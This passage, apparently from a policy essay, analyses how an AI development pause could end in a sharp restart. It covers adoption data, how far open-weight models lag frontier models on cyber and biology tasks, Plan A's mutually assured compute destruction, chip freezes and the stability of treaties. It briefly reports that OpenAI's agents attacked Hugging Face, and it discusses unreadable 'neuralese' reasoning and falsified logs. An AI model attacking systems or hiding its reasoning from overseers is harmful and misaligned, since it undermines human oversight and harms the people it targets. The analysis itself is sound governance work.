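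This result probably helps little with a sudden restart. It relies on safety measures that cover several developments at no extra cost, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which covers every laboratory at once, unlike protective equipment that each laboratory has to buy. The result also assumes that policy adjusts as soon as progress speeds up. If a court strikes down a training cap overnight, every developer can start a large run before any regulator responds.

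### Finding out how danger depends on speed

To see what the exponent ζ means in practice, suppose a company has a fixed number of people testing its models, and their chance of missing a dangerous fault is inversely proportional to the time they have. If models improve twice as fast, testers have half as long for each step and are twice as likely to miss a dangerous fault. The risk per step doubles, so ζ is 2. If the company can instead double its testing by running more AI agents, the risk per step stays the same and ζ is 1. In this example, ζ depends on whether testing capacity grows as fast as capability.

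Developers could measure part of this directly by planting known faults in a model, giving separate teams two, four and eight weeks to find them, and recording how many each team misses. To study jumps between models, they could give one team a series of intermediate models and another only the first and last, with the same total time, then compare what the teams find in the last one. If the second team misses many more faults, large jumps add a danger that more testers would not remove.

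Companies' own records could also help. Anthropic, for example, could check whether the faulty training environments it found in April were more common among those it added in its busiest months. If so, haste was probably part of the cause. The timing of incidents could help separate the two hazards. A cluster of incidents while a company trains and first tests a model suggests step hazard, and a steady rate over the following year suggests state hazard.

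Comparing fast and slow periods of AI progress doesn't separate the effect of speed from that of capability. Serious incidents followed the faster progress that began with reasoning models, but the models were also much stronger by then, and stronger models would be more dangerous at any speed. Comparing companies that reached the same level of capability at different speeds would be fairer, although the later ones may have learned from the first company's mistakes.

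All of this evidence would come from small failures, and the exponent ζ could be different for a catastrophe. The evidence would still help, because Gan now assumes without data that ζ is 1, and people who fear an overhang assume, also without data, that it is higher.

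## Do adoption and defences catch up when they get time?

A delay that lasts beyond the restart is useful only if businesses and defenders use the extra time. AI progress has not stalled for long since the technology came into wide use, so the evidence on whether they would comes from years when models kept improving.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and from September 2023 it asked whether they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. By that measure, according to the think tank EIG, use rose from 4.6% of firms at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, including marketing and accounts, and the figure was 17.3%. If the two series are joined, adoption appears to rise by almost three-quarters in two months, but the new wording probably accounts for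 nearly all of that increase.

On the new question, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 19.8% for the period ending 3 May. TechInformed, describing a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, puts the figure for the whole second quarter at just over 21%. The Census Bureau found no significant change since December among firms with fewer than 20 employees.

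Other surveys give far higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three from late 2025, which found that about 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of workers were at firms that used some kind of AI. These can all be roughly right because they measure different things. In a town with nine shops of five people each and one factory of 255, where only the factory uses AI, 10% of firms have adopted it but 85% of workers are at a firm that has. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half the workforce.

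### Wide use and shallow use

None of these numbers measures how much work people do with AI. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports a survey that asks workers about their hours.

| | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which AI helped | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

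Dividing the last row by the one above it shows that AI saved about 23 minutes per assisted hour in 2024 and 21 minutes in 2026. Models improved greatly in that time, yet all of the extra saving came from people using AI for more hours. The figures are workers' own guesses, and newer users may be less skilled, so the small fall means little, but the lack of a rise is more interesting. Estimates of the hours also vary, with TechInformed citing 5.2% for January and February 2026.

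Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by most of the workers who do them. Even in the occupations where AI use is most common, workers use it for different parts of the job. Firms show the same pattern. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. In a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through its training programme, 86% used AI, but only 18% of those had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

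Profits have changed even less. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their company was scaling AI agents beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. But 37% of all respondents said AI had contributed at all to operating profit, about the same as in 2025, although 80% said it had made them personally more productive. Many respondents were senior executives, who, as Allen notes, may feel pressure to report AI use, so the flat profit figure is probably more trustworthy than the one for personal productivity.

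### What is holding adoption back

Time would remove some of the obstacles to adoption. When the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked firms in its region in August 2026 why they had not adopted AI, more than a third of non-adopters cited privacy or security concerns, a similar share cited accuracy, and roughly a third said they lacked staff with the right skills, according to the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics. Staff can learn during a halt, and lawyers can settle the privacy rules. But fixing accuracy problems may require better models, which a halt would delay. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) reports that most non-adopters in the national data say AI doesn't apply to their operations. Two more years with the same models might not change their minds.

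People who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users who do similar work. This is the best evidence that time by itself helps adoption. Equitable Growth takes it to mean that workers learn from experience, but the difference may partly be due to enthusiasts starting earlier.

Better models don't reliably speed up adoption either. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* describes flat adoption in 2025. The share of adults using generative AI at work every day rose from 12.1% in August 2024 to 12.6% a year later, while frontier models were improving faster than ever. But large companies took up agents quickly in the following year, after agents had become much better at long tasks. So improving models may matter a lot for some uses and hardly at all for others, and national averages don't distinguish between them.

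AI-assisted work hours grew about 28% a year between 2024 and 2026. At that rate, they would rise from 6.3% of all work hours to about 10% during a two-year halt. Even if stable models doubled the growth rate, the figure would only reach about 15%. Nobody knows what share of hours AI could usefully help with, so it's unclear how much of the deployment overhang this growth would close. Two years looks very unlikely to be enough to close it completely, unless the useful share is surprisingly small.

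Adoption during a pause also depends on what the pause restricts. A former governor of India's central bank argues in Mint that slowing data-centre construction would allow time to introduce AI more deliberately, but notes that this would also make AI more expensive to use. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs already limited their use of AI. A cap on training alone, by contrast, would leave new chips free to serve customers.

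### How soon anyone can download it

Defenders have limited time because attackers eventually get the strongest models too. A developer can monitor the users of a closed model and ban some of them, but it can't do this to people running their own copies of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capabilities index. The gap in scores was 8 points, or seven months of progress at the index's recent pace of 14 points a year. The two estimates can differ this much because closed models improve in steps. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from early April 2026, scored 149.9, almost exactly what GPT-5 had scored eight months before. Less than two weeks later, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed only five months before,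 so a gain of less than two points shortened the apparent lag by three months.

*How far behind are open models?* adds that public benchmarks seem to understate the gap, which appears almost twice as large on private ones. A range of four to eight months fits the evidence better than any single figure.

The lag matters most in computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on single skills, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on whole attacks against simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that recent open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

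AISI measured this lag before open models had matched a large jump in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out, and it warns against assuming that the lag will stay the same. Open models seem to have taken longer this time. With a four-month lag, they would have reached the April level in August, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best of them, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks as of October. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a joint British and American evaluation also found Kimi K3 far behind the leading US models at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. The longer lag probably gave defenders a few extra months to prepare for the most serious new abilities.

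### How soon it becomes cheap

AISI also published what the models cost, at advertised prices. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

| Ability | Closed model and its cost | Comparable open model and its cost | Months between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single skills, at Opus 4.5's level | Opus 4.5, $12.50 a task | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $0.28 a task | 5 |
| Single skills, at Opus 4.6's level | Opus 4.6, $15.17 a task | GLM-5.2, $6.12 a task | 4 |
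| Attack on a whole network, at Opus 4.5's level | Opus 4.5, $85 a run | GLM-5.2, $46 a run | Just under 7 |

In November 2025, a criminal with $1,000 who wanted to try the first kind of task on as many targets as possible could have paid for 80 attempts with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic monitors. Five months later, the same money would have paid for about 3,570 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hardware that nobody monitors. So for single skills, an ability becomes cheap about five months after it first appears.

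The wait is longer for whole-network attacks. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 after almost seven months, at a little over half the price. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19 but didn't get nearly as far, so the price of an attack that difficult had not yet collapsed. The 45-fold fall in the first row may also overstate how much prices dropped. AISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved every time, which are presumably the easier ones, and the difference partly reflects how two companies set their prices. It would be a mistake to convert the 45-fold figure into an annual rate.

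### Fixing flaws before attackers reach them

Suppose that on the day a new frontier model comes out, it finds a batch of flaws in widely used software. The software's makers take a month to publish fixes, and every two months after that, half of the owners who haven't installed them do so. The share of systems still exposed when a downloadable model can exploit the flaws depends on how far downloadable models lag behind the frontier.

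| Lag of downloadable models | Systems still exposed |
|---|---|
| 10 months | 4% |
| 7 months | 13% |
| 5 months | 25% |
| 4 months | 35% |

The exposed share is eight times as large with a four-month lag as with a ten-month lag, the two ends of the range AISI has measured since early 2025. Slower installation also increases the exposed share. If owners took four months instead of two to halve the number of exposed systems, a ten-month lag would leave 21% exposed instead of 4%.

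The example assumes favourable conditions for defenders. An attacker can compare a program before and after a repair to work out what was wrong with it, so publishing the repair can start a race between attackers and users who haven't installed it. The evaluation of Kimi K3 tested a similar skill on 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Attackers who get round a closed model's safeguards also don't have to wait for a downloadable model.

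Hugging Face had no such window in July 2026, because its attackers were OpenAI's own agents. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, then about a month old, to help defend itself. It also reports that the network company Cisco has released open-weight models that look for vulnerabilities in code. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks that is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

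Both could be right about different organisations. A technology company with its own security engineers can start using a new model within days. A hospital may have to wait for a scanner's manufacturer to approve an update, then find an hour when nobody needs the scanner. AISI's advice that defenders have a short window to prepare is most useful to organisations like the technology company, though they probably needed it less than hospitals did.

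### Biology

Biological defences take longer, because someone has to manufacture respirators, fit air filters in buildings or test a vaccine on people.

AI models already have skills that could help attackers, at least as measured in tests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first matched its PhD-level experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and have since exceeded them by up to 60%. They also beat experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting lab work. The report puts the general lag of open models at four to eight months. If that holds for biology, downloadable models reached the experts' level on such questions by about August 2025. A novice would still need equipment, materials and manual skill to produce a working pathogen, but a halt now wouldn't make the models' advice unavailable.

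A halt can delay the next dangerous ability. Suppose a government needs three years to stockpile respirators and build factories that can replenish the stockpile. Without a halt, a dangerous new design ability would appear in frontier models in one year and in downloadable models eight months later. Now suppose a halt starts today and lasts two years.

| | New ability becomes downloadable | Stockpile complete by then |
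|---|---|---|
| No halt | Month 20 | 56% |
| Halt, all lost progress recovered at once | Month 32 | 89% |
| Halt, nothing recovered | Month 44 | 100% |

Even with full catch-up, the ability comes a year late, because it can't appear during the halt. The halt would not delay an ability that was due in the third year in that case. A halt therefore helps slow physical defences most if it starts just before a dangerous ability would have appeared, provided that somebody is already building the stockpile.

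### What a stall would change

With the frontier fixed, open models would probably catch up with it within a year and defenders would lose their lead, but the flaws would start to run out. A model of fixed ability can find only a limited number of flaws in a given program, and after a year in the software example only about 2% of systems would still be exposed to the first batch. While models keep improving, each new one finds flaws that the last one missed, and patching has to start again. The limited supply of flaws is a better reason to expect defences to catch up during a pause than anything in the adoption data. But people would have to repair flaws faster than they add new ones, and companies that now write much of their code with AI might not be doing so.

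The case that a stall would speed up adoption is much weaker. A stable model might encourage businesses to reorganise, but they might also lose interest once the announcements stop. Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that, if pacing becomes necessary, companies move resources from the riskiest research into making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI faster.

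A large company could test how a halt would affect adoption without waiting for one. It would give randomly chosen departments a single model for a year and the others every new release, then compare how many tasks each group does with AI and how much time it saves. An open-weight model would suit the first group, since no provider can change or withdraw it. If the departments with the fixed model used AI for more tasks and saved more time, a halt would probably help adoption. If they fell behind, a halt would help adoption less than its supporters think.

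The company pauses of 2026 were too short to show up in quarterly surveys. The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they plan to use AI in the next six months. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to, and the share that did was slightly higher. If planned use began to rise faster soon after the start of a longer pause, that would be an early sign that firms were using the time to adopt AI.

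For security, it would be useful to record four dates for every serious flaw that an AI system finds: when the system found it, when a fix was released, when half of the affected systems had installed the fix, and when the first attack came. Governments could require makers of widely used software to report these dates, and could compare hospitals with technology companies. If attacks regularly come before half of the affected systems are fixed, even when no more capable AI model has been released for months, more time alone won't protect those systems.

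## How a pause could be designed to avoid a sharp restart

A restart can be sharp only if chips or methods build up during the pause and developers can use them quickly once it ends. Some pause designs try to prevent the buildup. The most detailed plan of 2026 instead lets an enormous number of chips accumulate and relies on governments to destroy them if the pause breaks down.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario of what its authors think governments should do, which they call Plan A. In it, companies are at first on course to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in 2030. The United States and China then agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The authors give something like this a 5–20% chance of happening, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours'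 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped write parts of the Plan A scenario, describes a deal in which two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down about 98.5% of the existing ones. The chips would go into data centres that both countries' auditors can inspect. Companies could keep training and selling models there, below a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the best human experts and use huge numbers of those AIs to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

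Most of the improvement before then would come from larger training runs. Companies would have to publish their research, and a joint body called the Consortium would decide which new methods are too dangerous to use.

Kokotajlo would rather see compute grow than algorithms improve, partly because people can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that much of the danger comes from new kinds of AI, and that larger versions of familiar kinds are only slightly riskier. Spare chips would also let companies use safer methods that need more compute. Today's models do much of their reasoning in readable text, but a more efficient design might reason in internal numbers that people can't follow, which researchers call neuralese. If readable reasoning took ten times as much compute, a company whose compute was growing quickly could have enough for it within a year or two,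 while a company with a fixed number of chips would have to work ten times more slowly.

Even the planned ending is fast, because in 2040 AIs that researchers have learned to trust begin an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Ending the slowdown before researchers have learned to trust the AIs would be far more dangerous, and one author estimates about a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or weakens badly within ten years. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, although the START treaties limited American and Russian weapons for decades.

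### Ten thousand times the compute

In his Forethought critique of Plan A, Davidson works out what would happen if the deal ended early. Compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and about another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion would be about 25 times as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and about 600 times as fast in 2040. Gan's models assume a weaker effect, in which a tenfold increase makes research 3.2 times as fast. The table shows how long an explosion would last if it would have taken a year in 2030.

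| Deal breaks down in | Compute compared with 2030 | Length at fivefold per tenfold | Length at 3.2-fold per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 37 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4 days |

The figures for 2040 are hard to believe, because some steps take time no matter how many chips a company has. If such steps take up a tenth of the original year, the explosion must last at least five weeks, which would still give a government very little time to respond. Kokotajlo himself says that a company one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033.

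Companies would publish their research, so everyone would know the banned methods, and a company that broke the deal could use them at once. More companies and countries would also own enough chips to start their own intelligence explosion. Davidson expects each to be tempted to go first, for fear that another will.

How much harm the chips that accumulate under the deal do depends on what would have happened without it. If an intelligence explosion in 2030 would almost certainly have killed everyone, a faster one later can hardly be worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion in 2030, the accumulated chips could cause a disaster that would otherwise not have happened.

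The same link between compute and speed makes the deal easier to enforce. Kokotajlo argues that if research needs a lot of compute, a hidden project with about 1% of the world's chips can't keep up with the legal ones. If compute matters less, the stored chips are a smaller risk and a hidden project is a larger one.

### Destroying the data centres

Plan A addresses the risk of a sharp restart through mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. American chips would need regular coded messages from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. If one country broke the deal, the other could stop sending the messages or seize the sites. Kokotajlo expects that the owners would destroy their own chips rather than let an enemy take them. Each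 country would keep a reserve about the size of its stock before the deal.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed that states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Under Plan A, both countries would agree to make their data centres easy to destroy, which Kokotajlo hopes would make war less likely.

Davidson doubts that inspectors would notice a violation in time. If an intelligence explosion takes two weeks, a delay of a few days could let the violator copy its models and methods elsewhere before it loses its data centres. Kokotajlo replies that companies would publish their research logs continuously, so rival companies and governments could spot trouble sooner than auditors who visit monthly. Public logs help much less if the violator can falsify them.

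Destroying the chips quickly could also be hard. A violator might secretly disable the shut-off mechanism and fly in troops to defend its sites. A third power makes quick destruction harder still. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach and others within America's, neither China nor America could stop a European violation alone.

Davidson worries most that nobody would give the order to destroy a violator's data centres. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking, but here it would stop a country from punishing a violator, because the country expects to lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent the violator from soon rebuilding, and Davidson thinks this would mean destroying most of the physical economy. China would also lose ground to the United States. In 2040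 of the scenario, China has 20% of the world's compute and the United States has 35%, but China has 8% of the reserves that survive and the United States has 80%.

Kokotajlo agrees that the cost of destroying data centres would be huge, and he wants it to be, so that governments don't do it over a tariff. He also concedes that if a violation looked dangerous but would probably turn out fine, other countries might do nothing and hope. He thinks the world would still be better off after several slower years. Whether he is right depends on how much researchers learned about safety in those years, because the intelligence explosion that followed would be much faster.

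Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb a violator's data centres without waiting for human approval. That would remove human hesitation, but a false alarm could wreck both countries' economies. Governments would also have to trust AI with the decision during a pause they had adopted because they didn't trust it.

### Freezing chips first

Davidson would start by banning new AI compute and chip factories, and let capability rise slowly through better methods. If the agreement broke down, developers would at first have only the chips they already owned, because new data centres and chip factories take years to build.

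Under a deal like Plan A, two years of normal purchases would give the invented company 16 times as many chips, which would add 12 points as they arrived. If the deal then broke down, the banned methods could add up to 8 more points, and research would go about four times as fast under Gan's assumption. If the company's chips were frozen for two years instead, better methods would add about 4 points, and a breakdown would release almost no further gains because the company would already be using those methods.

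A freeze might lead developers to turn to neuralese (model reasoning that people can't read) sooner, because they would have less compute to spare. Better methods can also leak to hidden projects, unlike new data centres. Davidson suggests favouring methods that work only in very large runs, and designing software that runs badly on any other project's chips. Experiments on the Transformer showed that some of the most important methods help large runs most, but a government can't count on this being true of every discovery.

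Kokotajlo and Davidson both argue from reversibility but reach opposite conclusions. Kokotajlo is right that nobody can take back a published method, and Davidson is right that few governments would scrap chips their economies depend on, even if the treaty allowed it. Davidson's order leaves more choices open, because a government that starts with a freeze can permit more chips later. Davidson isn't sure which plan is safer overall. Kokotajlo calls the freeze a "very reasonable alternative plan" and says he would be very happy with it.

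### Limits on how companies use their chips

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also proposes rules that the United States could adopt without China. Under one of them, companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. They would have to publish the safety research, including most of its code, so that they couldn't secretly use it to get ahead.

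A limit set as a percentage of a company's chips becomes less effective over time if the company keeps buying chips. Consider a hypothetical company that has 300,000 chips and uses half of them for capability research. A 5% limit would at first cut that research to 15,000 chips, a tenth of what it had. After about 20 months of normal purchases, 5% of the company's chips would be 150,000, as many as it used for research before the limit, and after two years it would be 240,000. Under the proposal, the government would therefore measure capability regularly and adjust the percentages.

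If a court struck the rule down, the company could return to using half of its chips for research, ten times as many as the day before. Lowering the required percentages over 18 months would spread out this increase. But the company's total stock would grow eightfold in that time, so its research compute would still rise 80-fold, compared with eightfold in ordinary times.

Another proposal would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would create much less overhang, because companies could still train and sell their newest models. When the rule ended, their researchers could switch to a model about nine months better. For the invented company, that jump is 7.5 points, whether the rule lasted one year or five. The jump would be larger if AI progress were faster, which is also when the rule would slow progress most.

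The paper's preferred rule is a limit on risk, perhaps 1% a month. Outside assessors would estimate how dangerous each company's work is, and companies could go faster when they had good evidence of safety. This limit would need more preparation than the other rules, and companies would press the assessors for low estimates.

*Agreements Have a Clock* compares these kinds of rule when a foreign rival keeps racing. If both countries go at full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 80%. Requiring 70% for customers and 25% for safety lowers it to 41%. But restricting researchers to older models raises it to 87%, and limiting monthly risk raises it to 97%, even though both rules reduce the danger from the leading country's own models. Both rules slow the leader most when its models are nearly at their strongest, which lets the rival catch up with dangerous models of its own. These figures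 assume that the danger ends once either country reaches the final level, and use the same invented scenario as Gan's other results.

The Institute for Progress's proposal is looser, since companies would only move resources from the riskiest research into safer automation and wider use of existing AI. This would help close the deployment overhang. But companies could later move the chips serving customers back to research. Without a limit on chip purchases, the hardware overhang would therefore grow much as it does under a required percentage.

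### Stopping research as well, or only training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an international agreement that would restrict both large training runs and dangerous research until developers can build superintelligence safely. MIRI accepts that this would give up America's technological lead and some benefits of AI, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Stopping research would prevent most of the algorithmic overhang if the ban worked, but it wouldn't prevent a hardware overhang unless the countries also limited chip production.

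Kokotajlo's main objection to stopping everything is that the agreement would eventually fail and progress would resume at full speed. That objection applies at least as strongly to Plan A, because far more compute would be available when the deal failed. He would reply that Plan A gives researchers much stronger AIs to help them solve the safety problem before then.

Another way to limit a hardware overhang is to let companies add chips that can run models but can't train them. In the Plan A scenario, governments refit existing data centres for inference only. Chips that train one model must constantly exchange results, so a device that limits this traffic could make large training runs impractical while still allowing most customer use. If the invented company added only inference chips for two years, its largest training run could use no more chips than before.

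These chips would still leave some overhang. A company could use them to generate answers for later reinforcement learning and to run many more AI agents to do research. Companies could also remove the devices after the pause broke down, perhaps within weeks. A chip with one model's parameters permanently built in would be much safer in this respect, but would become useless when customers wanted a better model.

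### Who could restart first

Each design could end in several ways, and the likeliest first mover is usually whoever has most of the stored input.

| Design | What builds up | How it could end | Who could restart first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Chips and banned methods | A joint decision around 2040, or one country breaks the deal | Any of many projects with large data centres |
| Chip freeze | Little, apart from know-how in building chips | Governments gradually permit new chips | Whoever had the most chips at the start, or a hidden project with leaked methods |
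| Required percentages for customers and safety | Chips that serve customers | Repeal, a court ruling, or fear of China | The American company with the most chips |
| Nine-month-old models for research | Newer models that researchers may not use | As above | The company with the best new model, on the first day |
| Voluntary shift towards spreading benefits | Chips that serve customers | One company changes its mind | That company |
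| MIRI's agreement | Chips, unless production also stops | Countries agree that AI is safe to build, or the deal fails | The country with the most chips, or a hidden project |
| Inference-only chips | Answers for later training, and chips for running AI agents | Companies remove the devices or buy ordinary chips | Whoever can get training chips soonest |

A government that restricts only its own companies can also end the restriction when a rival gets close. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up with the United States, which could speed up again in that time. It considers a way to destroy chips less important for domestic rules because those rules would last only about a year. It estimates that an international deal could last for decades, so chips would accumulate for much longer.

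### How long two rivals would keep to a deal

Gan's paper on agreements examines when a deal stops being worth keeping. Suppose a rival country starts six months behind the leader. Much of its progress comes from copying the leader, and that copying slows as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had halted. If both countries pause but keep adding chips, a rival that cheats after a year has more compute than one that cheats at the start, and it catches up in 8.6 months. After two years it needs only 5.74 months, although the gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed.

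The other country has to discover the cheating before the rival catches up. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if both race. Getting caught restarts the race, so cheating costs the rival 2.2 if the other country finds out in time. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

3.2 − 2.2 × p ≤ 2.5

where p is the chance of getting caught in time. This gives a p of at least 32%. A shorter catch-up time means that inspectors must work harder to reach 32%, and each country will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring, the difference between complying and racing. At the cost Gan assumes, 1.5 buys enough monitoring to reach 32% in 6.89 months. The rival's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months, and both countries would then rather race than pay for the monitoring.

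| Change to the example | Last month in which the deal holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Both countries do the same safety research and can verify it | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months after the discovery | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Equal rivals, for whom a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

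Shared safety research makes a pause agreement last longer because it makes complying safer for both countries and cheating relatively less tempting. Cheaper monitoring helps even more. The 80,000 Hours summary estimates that verification equipment would add only 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre, but the equipment isn't ready. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that by AI 2040's own assessment, work on several essential systems hasn't started or is behind schedule.

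Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the 18.9 months are not a forecast for a real treaty. The example also treats being overtaken as a lasting loss. In Gan's model, a rival that cheats from the start of a three-year pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final level first after it restarts. The deal therefore needs this much monitoring only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it to attack.

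Gan also finds some support for Davidson's worry that nobody would respond if a country cheated. If governments believed in the scenario's 80% risk from a race, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the threat credible, but at the assumed monitoring cost the deal would then hold only until month 10.4.

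The example is a problem for Plan A, whose final pause is meant to last five years while compute keeps growing. Plan A would also let other countries catch up in chips and methods. In Gan's model, a rival six months behind with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, even at the start of the pause. That is too short for the deal to hold unless monitoring is cheaper. A chip freeze looks much better by this measure, because a rival's catch-up time stops shrinking when its compute stops growing.

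If compute keeps growing, the treaty's deadlines have to get shorter. In the first month of Gan's example, the rival needs 12 months to catch up, so inspectors who take ten months to discover cheating are fast enough. A year later, the rival needs only 8.6 months, and the same inspectors are too slow.
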